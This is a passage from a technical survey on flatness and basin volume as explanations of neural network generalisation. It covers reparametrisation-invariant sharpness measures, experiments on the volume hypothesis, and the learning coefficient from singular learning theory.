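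Training also does not arrive at one of the equivalent settings at random. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant. Starting from $(0.1,\,0.2)$, it ends with a sharpness of 2.0002, almost the lowest possible. Starting from $(10,\,0)$, it ends near $(10,\,0.1)$ with a sharpness of about 100. The difference comes entirely from the scale of the starting weights. Larger steps would rule out the sharp solution. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$, so the network can settle there only if $h$ is at most $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. Raw sharpness therefore does affect the optimiser, which moves in the raw coordinates.

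Among the solutions that a given training recipe actually reaches, the flatter ones may still generalise better. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima found in practice follow this pattern. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples "pathological" and points to strong correlations between sharpness and test error. This reply is fair, because a network constructed by rescaling is no evidence against a correlation among trained networks, but it doesn't explain why the correlation exists.

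Dinh and colleagues also argued that flatness depends on the coordinates used for the weights. If we write a weight as $w=10u$ and treat $u$ as the parameter, the curvature becomes 100 times larger. A non-linear change of coordinates can even change which of two minima is flatter. Practitioners make such changes when they use weight normalisation, for instance, which writes a weight vector as $s\,v/\|v\|$. The length of $v$ has no effect on the function, but scaling $v$ can make the non-zero curvatures with respect to $v$ arbitrarily large or small.

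Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, stress that changing coordinates is a different problem from rescaling layers. Rescaling moves the network to another point on the same loss surface, while a change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers. A correction to the flatness measure can solve one problem without solving the other.

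### Measuring changes as a fraction of each weight

Several proposed measures do give the two versions of the small network the same value:

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness, either layer | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

Adaptive sharpness considers changes in proportion to each weight, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) credits a measure of this kind to Kwon and colleagues (2021) and Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023). In its Hessian form, it replaces $H$ with $DHD$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the absolute weights $|w_i|$. In the two-weight network,

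$$DHD=\begin{pmatrix}a^2b^2&ab\\ab&a^2b^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

wherever $ab=1$, and the eigenvalues are 0 and 2.

The measure does not change under any positive rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function, whether the rescaling applies to single neurons or whole layers. It adds little computation, only a multiplication by the weights before and after each product with the Hessian. However, it implicitly treats zero as a special value. A weight of exactly zero cannot change by a percentage, so the measure ignores curvature in that weight's direction.

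Adding a constant to the weights can also change the adaptive sharpness. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and weights of 0 and 0.693, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 and the adaptive sharpness is 0.107. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the adaptive sharpness to 47.6.

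*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries. Their attention layers typically use two weight matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the other leaves the function the same. This mixes weights together, so scaling each weight separately does not correct for it.

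### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a correction for one layer at a time. They multiply the squared norm of the layer's weights by the largest eigenvalue, or the trace, of the Hessian for that layer. Multiplying the layer's weights by $\lambda$ multiplies their squared norm by $\lambda^2$ and divides the curvature by $\lambda^2$, so the product stays the same. The product can still change when individual neurons are rescaled.

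Their later measure, from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), is more refined:

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Here $w_s$ is the row of weights leading into unit $s$ of the chosen layer, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. The idea behind the formula is a simple identity. If $\phi$ is the list of features entering the layer, $w$ the layer's weight matrix and $A$ any small matrix, then

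$$w(\phi+A\phi)=(w+wA)\phi .$$

Changing the features proportionally has the same effect as changing the weights proportionally. At a minimum of the loss, relative flatness approximates how much the loss rises when the features of the training examples shift slightly and the labels stay the same.

This gives Petzka and colleagues a reason to expect flatness to be connected with performance on new data, which invariance alone does not provide. If a new example looks like a slightly shifted training example and has the same label, a network that tolerates such shifts will handle it well. They state that the argument needs labels to be locally constant in feature space, and in their synthetic experiment the correlation between flatness and generalisation vanished when this condition failed.

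The measure is invariant to rescaling layers and individual neurons, except for the neurons that produce $\phi$. Normalising each feature by its spread over the sample before computing the measure handles that exception. The computation requires the Hessian of only one layer, but someone has to choose the layer, and the features entering it are taken as given.

Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness both still depend on how confident the classifier is. For the logistic classifier in the previous section, multiplying the weights by five made the curvature about 2,300 times smaller. The squared weights grow 25-fold, so both measures still fall by a factor of about 90, even though every classification stays the same.

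### Fisher-based measures

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change with its parameters. It is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the network's own predictions.

*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fisher-Rao norm, $w^\top F w$, where $w$ is the vector of all the weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes the norm as an invariant measure of sharpness in architectures that meet the assumptions used to derive it.

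In a bias-free ReLU network with $L$ layers, multiplying every weight by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Differentiating at $c=1$ gives $Jw=Lf$, where $J$ is the parameter Jacobian and $f$ the list of outputs. For squared loss, where $F=J^\top J/n$, the norm $w^\top F w$ is therefore $L^2$ times the mean squared output. It is invariant because it depends only on the outputs. At interpolation the outputs equal the targets, so the norm is the same for every solution and cannot distinguish a network that generalises from one that does not.

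Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}H)$ instead. A smooth change of coordinates transforms $F$ and $H$ in the same way, so the trace stays the same. They assume that $F$ is positive definite, since otherwise it has no inverse. But this assumption fails for the networks that Dinh and colleagues considered. Rescaling two layers of a ReLU network leaves the outputs unchanged for every input, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

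The trace has another problem even where the inverse exists. When $F$ is computed on the training inputs, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy, and also for squared loss with the usual scaling. The trace is therefore the number of parameters plus a contribution from the residual term. At an interpolating minimum with squared loss, that contribution is zero, so the trace is again the same for every solution.

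In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $F$ and add a small constant $\lambda$ to each entry, which gives $\sum_i H_{ii}/(F_{ii}+\lambda)$. They acknowledge that this sum is only approximately invariant. In a ReLU network the residual term has a zero diagonal, so accurate estimates of $H_{ii}$ and $F_{ii}$ should nearly agree. Each parameter then contributes close to 1 if its Fisher entry is far above $\lambda$ and close to 0 if it is far below. The sum is therefore roughly the number of parameters whose Fisher entries exceed $\lambda$, which the researcher sets.

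### Invariance and the choice of metric

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that keeping track of the metric used to measure distance is enough for invariance under changes of coordinates, without the Fisher matrix. A metric $G$ assigns a small step $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, and ordinary sharpness implicitly uses the identity matrix for $G$. They replace $H$ with $G^{-1}H$ and convert both matrices whenever the coordinates change. In the earlier example of $w=10u$, the curvature and the metric both become 100 times larger, so their ratio does not change. The eigenvalues, trace and determinant of $G^{-1}H$ are invariant at a minimum.

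They also showed that ignoring the metric can change a Bayesian score for comparing models, which includes the determinant of the Hessian. The score was −212.7 for the original network. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalisation and recalculated the score without accounting for the metric, they got −227.1, although the loss was identical.

This answers the argument about coordinates, but it works for every metric, so it gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't resolve the two-weight example, because $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are different points and the identity metric still gives 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave symmetries to future work. To make the two points equally sharp, the metric has to vary with the weights. The choice $G=\mathrm{diag}(1/a^2,\,1/b^2)$ does this and gives eigenvalues 0 and 2 at both points, so adaptive sharpness is one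 choice of metric. The choice can also affect conclusions. When Kristiadi and colleagues used the metric implied by each optimiser, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent.

Another approach is to treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure curvature on the smaller space of these points, called the quotient. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness this way. In the two-weight example, the quotient is the line of values $t=ab$, and the loss $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ has curvature 1. But this curvature depends on the metric chosen for the quotient, which Miyagawa assumes is fixed in advance. If we measure distance along the same line in units of $u$, where $t=u^3$, the curvature at the solution is 9.

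*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives the metric from the network's outputs on the training examples, which is less arbitrary. The construction requires symmetries to account for every direction in parameter space that leaves those outputs unchanged, but networks with far more parameters than training examples have many other such directions.

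### When the proxy is not a function of the network

Even a well-defined invariant measure can lose its invariance when researchers compute something simpler in its place. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found this in two recent uses of relative flatness. Walter and colleagues (2026) had used it to certify that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss much, and Han and colleagues (2025) had used it as a training penalty. Both relied on an upper bound for the last layer. With weight matrix $W$, features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the exact measure for one example and the bound are

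$$\|h\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top PW)\;\le\;\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2),\qquad P=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

The bound is valid, but it depends on the raw size of the weights. In the two-class example above, adding 10 to both weights leaves the exact measure at 0.107 but raises the bound from 0.21 to 95. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row from every row of $W$, which gives the smallest bound among all shifted versions. Smaller shifts also raise the bound. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles it relative to the centred version, on average over the choice of class.

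He then tested whether the defect changes training. In 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, he shifted the last layer of one network until its bound was 100 times the centred value, then trained both networks for one step with the penalty. Afterwards, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair. In all five image classifiers trained end to end, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred penalty, the predictions in each pair still matched almost to the limit of numerical precision.

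The factor of 100 was a deliberate exaggeration. With those five classifiers stored in the ordinary way, the bound started only 10 to 12% above the centred value, and weight decay then reduced the difference. The tests therefore show that the penalty acts on more than the function, but they do not show that this distorted any published result by much.

The certificate has a more serious flaw, unrelated to the shift. Its derivation drops the slope of the loss because the slope is zero at a minimum, but this holds only for the average over the training set. The slopes for individual examples can be nonzero and cancel out. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best fit assigns probability 2/3 to label 1, and moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the formula allows.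 On trained CIFAR-10 networks, he used the curvature term alone to calculate how far the last-layer features could move before the loss rose by 0.10. The calculated distance was too large for 24% of 10,240 network–image pairs.

Even with centring, the bound was more than 100 times the exact measure in networks trained on modular addition. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the uncentred penalty lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the penalty and made scheduled changes to the optimiser. He concludes that these runs do not settle whether generalisation requires relative flatness itself.

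## From curvature to basin volume

If training finds some solutions more often simply because they take up more of parameter space, then the relevant property of a basin is its volume. Near a minimum, volume depends on the product of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace measures it. With millions of parameters, this product can differ enormously between two otherwise similar basins.

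### The low-loss ellipsoid

Consider all the points around a minimum where the loss is at most $T$ above its lowest value. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, a step of length $r$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_i r^2$, so the loss reaches the threshold at a distance of $\sqrt{2T/\lambda_i}$. The region is therefore an ellipsoid with one such half-width for each of the $M$ parameters, and its volume is

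$$V=B_M\prod_{i=1}^{M}\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\lambda_i}}=\frac{B_M\,(2T)^{M/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}} .$$

Here $B_M$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $M$ dimensions, and the determinant $\det H$ is the product of the eigenvalues of $H$.

Hebbar derives this formula in a primer, *Hessian and Basin volume*, and complains that most flatness measures in the literature track the Hessian's trace instead. With two parameters, a minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 has the same basin volume as one with curvatures 10 and 10, but their traces are 101 and 20. The steepest directions dominate the trace, whereas halving any curvature enlarges the volume by the same factor, whether that curvature is 100 or 0.001.

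When a model has many parameters, small differences in curvature produce huge differences in basin volume. In a model with a million parameters, doubling every curvature divides the volume by $2^{500{,}000}$, a number with about 150,000 digits. Even a 1% increase in every curvature divides it by about $10^{2161}$. If the chance of finding a basin were proportional to its volume, training would almost never end in the smaller of two such basins, unless the smaller kind vastly outnumbered the larger.

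The formula fails when any eigenvalue is zero, because the determinant is then zero and the computed volume is infinite. Most eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, and Dinh and colleagues showed that the true volume can also be infinite. The usual fix is to weight the volume by the probability distribution of the starting weights, so that regions far from any plausible starting point contribute almost nothing to it. Hebbar approximates this by adding a constant $\gamma$ to every eigenvalue. Weight decay contributes to $\gamma$ directly, and a Gaussian starting distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes a term of order $1/\sigma^2$. The negative base-2 logarithm of the weighted volume is then the number of bits needed to locate the basin, much like the number Hochreiter and Schmidhuber calculated from the size of a box.

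The choice of the constant $\gamma$ can decide which basin is larger. Suppose network A has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and network B has 1,500 eigenvalues of 0.1. All their other eigenvalues are zero. With $\gamma=0.01$, B's basin is larger by a factor of about $10^{221}$. With $\gamma=0.0001$, A's is larger by a factor of about $10^{250}$, because A has 500 more flat directions and a smaller $\gamma$ makes each of them longer. Dropping the zero eigenvalues is still an arbitrary choice, because it gives every flat direction the same arbitrary length.

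### Discarded information and orthogonal features

As the constant becomes very small, the number of flat directions affects the basin volume more than anything else does. Hebbar's argument about information loss concerns this number. Hebbar assumes squared loss, a perfect fit and one output per example, so the Hessian has the same rank as the parameter Jacobian $J$. With $n$ training examples, at least $M-n$ directions are flat, and there are more if the rows of $J$, the gradients of the output on each example, are linearly dependent.

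Rows become dependent when the network discards information:

1. Suppose several inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Everything the network computes after that layer is then the same for all of them.
2. Their gradients with respect to the later weights are therefore identical, and can differ only in the entries for earlier weights.
3. If $m$ inputs coincide in this way and there are fewer than $m-1$ earlier weights, their gradients must be linearly dependent. With more weights, dependence is still likelier than before.
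4. ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that outputs zero for an input also passes no gradient back to the weights before it.

A network with three parameters, $f(x)=d+b\,\mathrm{relu}(ax)$, shows the effect. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and −2, both with target 0.5. If $a$ is positive, the ReLU outputs zero for both inputs, and both gradients with respect to $(a,b,d)$ are $(0,0,1)$. The gradients have rank 1, so the minimum has two flat directions. If $a$ is negative, the ReLU outputs $|a|$ and $2|a|$, and the network can fit the data only with $b=0$. The gradients are then $(0,|a|,1)$ and $(0,2|a|,1)$, which have rank 2, so the minimum has one flat direction.

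However, the sharper solution is the constant function 0.5, while the flatter set includes functions with any slope on positive inputs. Throwing away information about the training inputs has made the basin broader but left the network's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. Dependent gradients on the training set are therefore not enough to make a network generalise.

*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) looks at the columns of $J$ instead of the rows. Each column contains the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter, evaluated on every training example. The paper treats each column as a feature, meaning a function of the input. At a perfect fit with squared loss, each entry of the Hessian is proportional to the inner product of two features, which is the sum of their products over the training set.

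Their example is $f(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x$, whose features are $1$, $x$ and $\cos x$. Replacing $\cos x$ with $2x$ gives a redundant feature. With training inputs −1, 0 and 1, the matrix of inner products is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&4\\0&4&8\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3, 10 and 0. The zero belongs to raising $\theta_1$ by 2 while lowering $\theta_2$ by 1, which cancels out. In general, the eigenvectors combine the features into mutually orthogonal ones, and the eigenvalues are their squared sizes. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a basin is broad when the network has few independent features and those features are small.

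Hebbar attributes flat directions to dependent examples, while McDougall and colleagues attribute them to redundant features. Both accounts give the same flat directions, because a matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns. McDougall and colleagues add the sizes of the eigenvalues in the other directions, which also enter the ellipsoid formula.

In comments on Hebbar's post, Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that the mathematics consists of well-established facts about smooth functions, so it would be surprising if they led to a substantial discovery about deep learning. He also warned that "information loss" might become just another name for a low-rank Jacobian. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only preparation for a claim about how networks lose information. He later accepted that the exact form of the claim was not relevant to practical networks, although he thought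 a version with a small determinant in place of low rank might still hold.

Becker-Kahn raised a similar problem with the word "feature". The cosine example is linear in its parameters, so its derivatives depend only on the input, but in a deep network they also depend on the current weights. Bushnaq answered that, for very small changes to the weights, the derivatives describe the network as if it were a single linear layer. He called the result "a suggestive hint" that inner products are the right way to define independent features, and said it was not a derivation.

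The objection is largely right. The same algebra applies to a polynomial fitted to data, so it can't explain why neural networks in particular generalise. But it turns a question about curvature into one about what a network computes, which may be easier to investigate.

Early experiments did not support counting flat directions. Hebbar found that their number did little to predict which solution training would reach in networks with about 20 parameters and four examples. *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, from the same training programme, describes 150 training runs for each of several small networks on XOR, a task with only four data points. Most runs were expected to end in the basins with the most flat directions, but the most common number was slightly below the maximum, and the maximum became rarer as the networks got wider. This may be because there are far more basins with slightly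 fewer flat directions. One commenter also pointed out that a basin's walls matter as well as its floor, which agrees with the ellipsoid formula, where volume also depends on the non-zero eigenvalues.

### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

Researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for two different claims about how volume explains generalisation. The basin version is that training tends to find regions of low training loss with large volumes. The share version is that, of all the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up most of the volume. Either could be true without the other, because training might favour large basins that generalise badly, or it might reach solutions quite unlike the typical one that fits the data.

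The share version has a simple theoretical motivation. Suppose we draw weights at random until a network fits every training example, a procedure called guess and check. If a fraction $p$ of all weight settings compute the correct function, we need at most about $1/p$ draws on average. A function with a 10% error rate fits $n$ independent examples with probability $0.9^n$. If $p$ is one in a million and there are 160 examples, we expect fewer than 0.05 such functions among those draws to fit them all. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe this argument and trace it to simplicity bias, the tendency of network architectures to devote far more of parameter space to simple functions than to complicated ones. They consider volume a consequence of that bias rather than a separate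 explanation.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around a trained network in which its predictions hardly change. They moved from the trained weights in a random direction and searched for the distance $r$ at which the predictions had changed by a set limit, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. The volume is proportional to the average of $r^M$ over all directions, where $M$ is the number of parameters, and they weighted it by the initialisation distribution to keep it finite.

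Averages of $r^M$ are very hard to estimate, because a few rare directions contribute nearly all of the total. Suppose half of an ellipsoid's million half-widths are 1 and the other half are 10. A random direction has components along both the short and long axes, and almost always reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.41. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of about 3.16, the geometric mean of the half-widths. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this bias. To find such directions in large networks, they use the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores.

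For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing such a network at random as one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed for single-precision storage. Either the estimated volume is still too small or the initialisation distribution is a poor code for trained weights. They say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

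They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. One had an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate "poison" set, so it fitted the training data but generalised worse. For much of training, this poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when its validation loss also began to diverge strongly from its loss on the poison set. It ended up with the smaller volume, as they had predicted.

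The volume estimates for Pythia fell throughout ordinary training, which makes sense if a network needs more precise weights to encode more knowledge. A larger volume can therefore mean that a network has learned less. The poisoning result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it compares a normal network with one trained to fail, so it is weaker evidence about differences between networks that people would use.

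### What more data does to volume

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (not the 2017 paper with a similar title), Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of correct data, without deliberately sabotaging any of them. For networks trained on larger datasets, they defined the basin as the region where the training loss on a small subset of the data stayed below 0.1. They estimated its volume from 500 random directions, scaled to match the size of the weights in each layer.

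On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images, but the first network's basin was much larger in the loss landscape for those images. The ordering was the same on CIFAR-10, where a fully connected network had test accuracies of 19.7% and 52.8%. This supports the basin version, because training on the small dataset led to the large basin rather than the small one. It also contradicts the idea that the flattest solution generalises best.

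Part of the difference may come from confidence, because a network trained on only 60 images can make their loss extremely small, leaving more room below the threshold. Fan and colleagues report that the ordering does not depend on their choice of threshold, so confidence is less likely to be the whole explanation.

One proposed explanation is that more data helps networks generalise by shrinking basins at different rates. A network that memorised 60 images fits the next 60 badly, so its basin soon disappears from the loss landscape as data is added. The basin of a network trained on more images shrinks more slowly, so it can end up among the largest left. In the image tasks, the greatest distance a network could move before crossing the threshold on its own training data fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples. The exponent was −0.18 for the standard MNIST network, so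 a thousand times more data cut the distance to about 28%. Volume falls by that factor raised to the power of the number of parameters.

Adding mislabelled images equal to only about 3% of the original training set noticeably shrank the basins, and shrank them more than adding the same amount of correctly labelled data. Most sharp solutions therefore seem to be bad, even though the best ones are also sharp. Fan and colleagues found that small batches led to larger basin volumes and better test accuracy when the dataset was held fixed, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues.

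Arithmetic modulo 97 and separating the arms of a spiral did not follow the pattern. On these tasks, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes landed in smaller basins than networks trained on still more data. Fan and colleagues reply that many small basins can have a large total volume. This is possible, but it weakens the test, because then measuring one basin at a time can't refute the basin version.

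### Drawing networks at random

Guess and check draws network weights at random, without using gradients, and keeps the networks that fit the training data. It therefore directly tests whether networks that generalise well make up a larger share of those that fit. The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the number of training examples. A random function labels 16 two-class examples correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues nevertheless tried the method in 2023 and reported that the networks it found generalised much like trained ones.

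Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 networks that fitted 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The large starting weights made the network very confident as soon as it fitted the data, so the gradients became tiny and training almost stopped. The scale of the weights didn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

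Peleg and Hein then started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check that already fitted the training data perfectly. Test accuracy improved in almost every case. Gradient descent therefore moved the networks towards an unusual part of the fitting region, contrary to the share version. Extra width improved networks trained by gradient descent but not randomly sampled ones. Extra depth generally made the random networks worse and never helped the trained ones. All these experiments used at most 32 training examples.

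Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using methods from statistical physics. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, they estimated how much of parameter space produces each combination of training loss and test performance, and called the logarithm of this amount entropy. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the high-entropy networks generally outperformed conventionally trained ones, and that the advantage was larger in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

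*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up, reports an even stronger advantage in grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and learns to generalise much later. Fan and colleagues had found that basin volume shrank steadily during grokking while test accuracy rose. The two results are compatible. Fan and colleagues measured the region around one network, whereas the follow-up concerns the total volume of all networks with a given performance, and many small basins can have a greater combined volume than one large basin.

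Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict, since Yang and colleagues had used far more data than Peleg and Hein. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, drawn from MNIST and the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, so volume became a count of networks. They estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, and some runs took nearly four weeks. The algorithm is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and penalises each combination of training and test accuracy it visits, which makes it less likely to return to combinations it has visited often. Once it visits every combination about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is.

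The table gives the advantage of full-batch gradient descent over a typical random network that fits the data, in percentage points of test accuracy.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
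| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The advantage fell in every row between 30 and 300 images, and in all but one between 300 and 600. With small-batch training, it grew slightly in three of the six cases between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that typical networks that fit the training data catch up as data grow.

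That conclusion depends partly on measuring the advantage in percentage points. For the base network on MNIST, the random network's error rate was 1.7 times that of the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times with 600. Measured by this ratio, gradient descent's advantage grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

Gradient training was also still ahead in every case at 600 images, so the experiment does not reach the point Yang and colleagues reported, where random networks match or beat trained ones. Dataset size may well explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in architecture, and Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with binary weights differ from the continuous-weight networks people normally train.

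## Minima whose curvature is zero: the learning coefficient

The ellipsoid formula for basin volume fails when some eigenvalues are zero, and adding a constant to every eigenvalue treats all the flat directions alike. Those directions can differ a great deal. Take a loss with one parameter, $L(w)=w^{2k}$. Its second derivative at the minimum is 2 for $k=1$ and zero for every larger $k$, so the Hessian cannot distinguish $k=2$ from $k=5$. But the loss stays below a threshold $\epsilon$ as long as $|w|<\epsilon^{1/(2k)}$, so the basin broadens as $k$ grows. For a threshold of one in a million:

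| $k$ | Second derivative at the minimum | Width of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, describes such minima by the exponent $1/(2k)$ instead of the curvature.

### How volume shrinks with the threshold

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region near a minimum $w^*$ where the loss is less than $\epsilon$ above its value at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

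$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$, which usually makes only a minor correction, is its multiplicity. Watanabe defined $\lambda$ for the whole parameter space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. The loss here is the expected loss on fresh data, not the training loss. When $m=1$, halving a small loss threshold divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying the weights takes $\lambda$ more bits.

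If the Hessian has full rank and there are $d$ parameters, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. The curvatures affect only the constant $c$. The losses $\tfrac12(100w_1^2+w_2^2)$ and $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ therefore have the same learning coefficient, 1, although the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the first is a hundred times that of the second.

For $w^{2k}$ the coefficient is $1/(2k)$. The loss $w_1^4w_2^6$ is less obvious, because it is zero along both axes and the two valleys cross at the origin. In the quarter-square where both weights lie between 0 and 1, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w_2<\epsilon^{1/6}w_1^{-2/3}$. Integrating over $w_1$ gives an area of

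$$3\epsilon^{1/6}-2\epsilon^{1/4}.$$

For small $\epsilon$ the first term dominates, so the broader valley determines the exponent and $\lambda=1/6$, compared with $d/2=1$ for a full-rank minimum in two dimensions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the general method, which is to change coordinates until the loss is a product of powers like this one, then take the smallest of certain ratios of exponents. For $w_1^4w_2^6$ the ratios are 1/4 and 1/6. Finding the right coordinates is hard, and mathematicians have exact values only for special kinds of network.

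Smooth, invertible changes of parameters leave $\lambda$ unchanged. In the rescaling example, the points $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both have $\lambda=1/2$, even though their largest curvatures are 2 and 100.01.

### Free energy and expected error

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior distribution $\varphi$ over all of them, multiplies the prior by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the training loss on $n$ examples, and predicts by averaging over the resulting distribution, the posterior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight before normalising. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states its behaviour for large $n$:

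$$F_n=-\log\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\; nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n ,$$

where $w_0$ is an optimal setting. The $\log n$ term comes from volume. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum get negligible weight, and the rest fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. With a full-rank Hessian the penalty becomes $\tfrac d2\log n$, as in the standard Bayesian information criterion for comparing models.

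In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020) sketch how to derive the expected error from the free energy. Adding one example raises the free energy by the learner's loss on that example. Apart from the loss that no model could avoid, the average increase is $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$. With 50,000 examples, the excess test loss is about 0.01 for a learning coefficient of 500 and 0.002 for a coefficient of 100.

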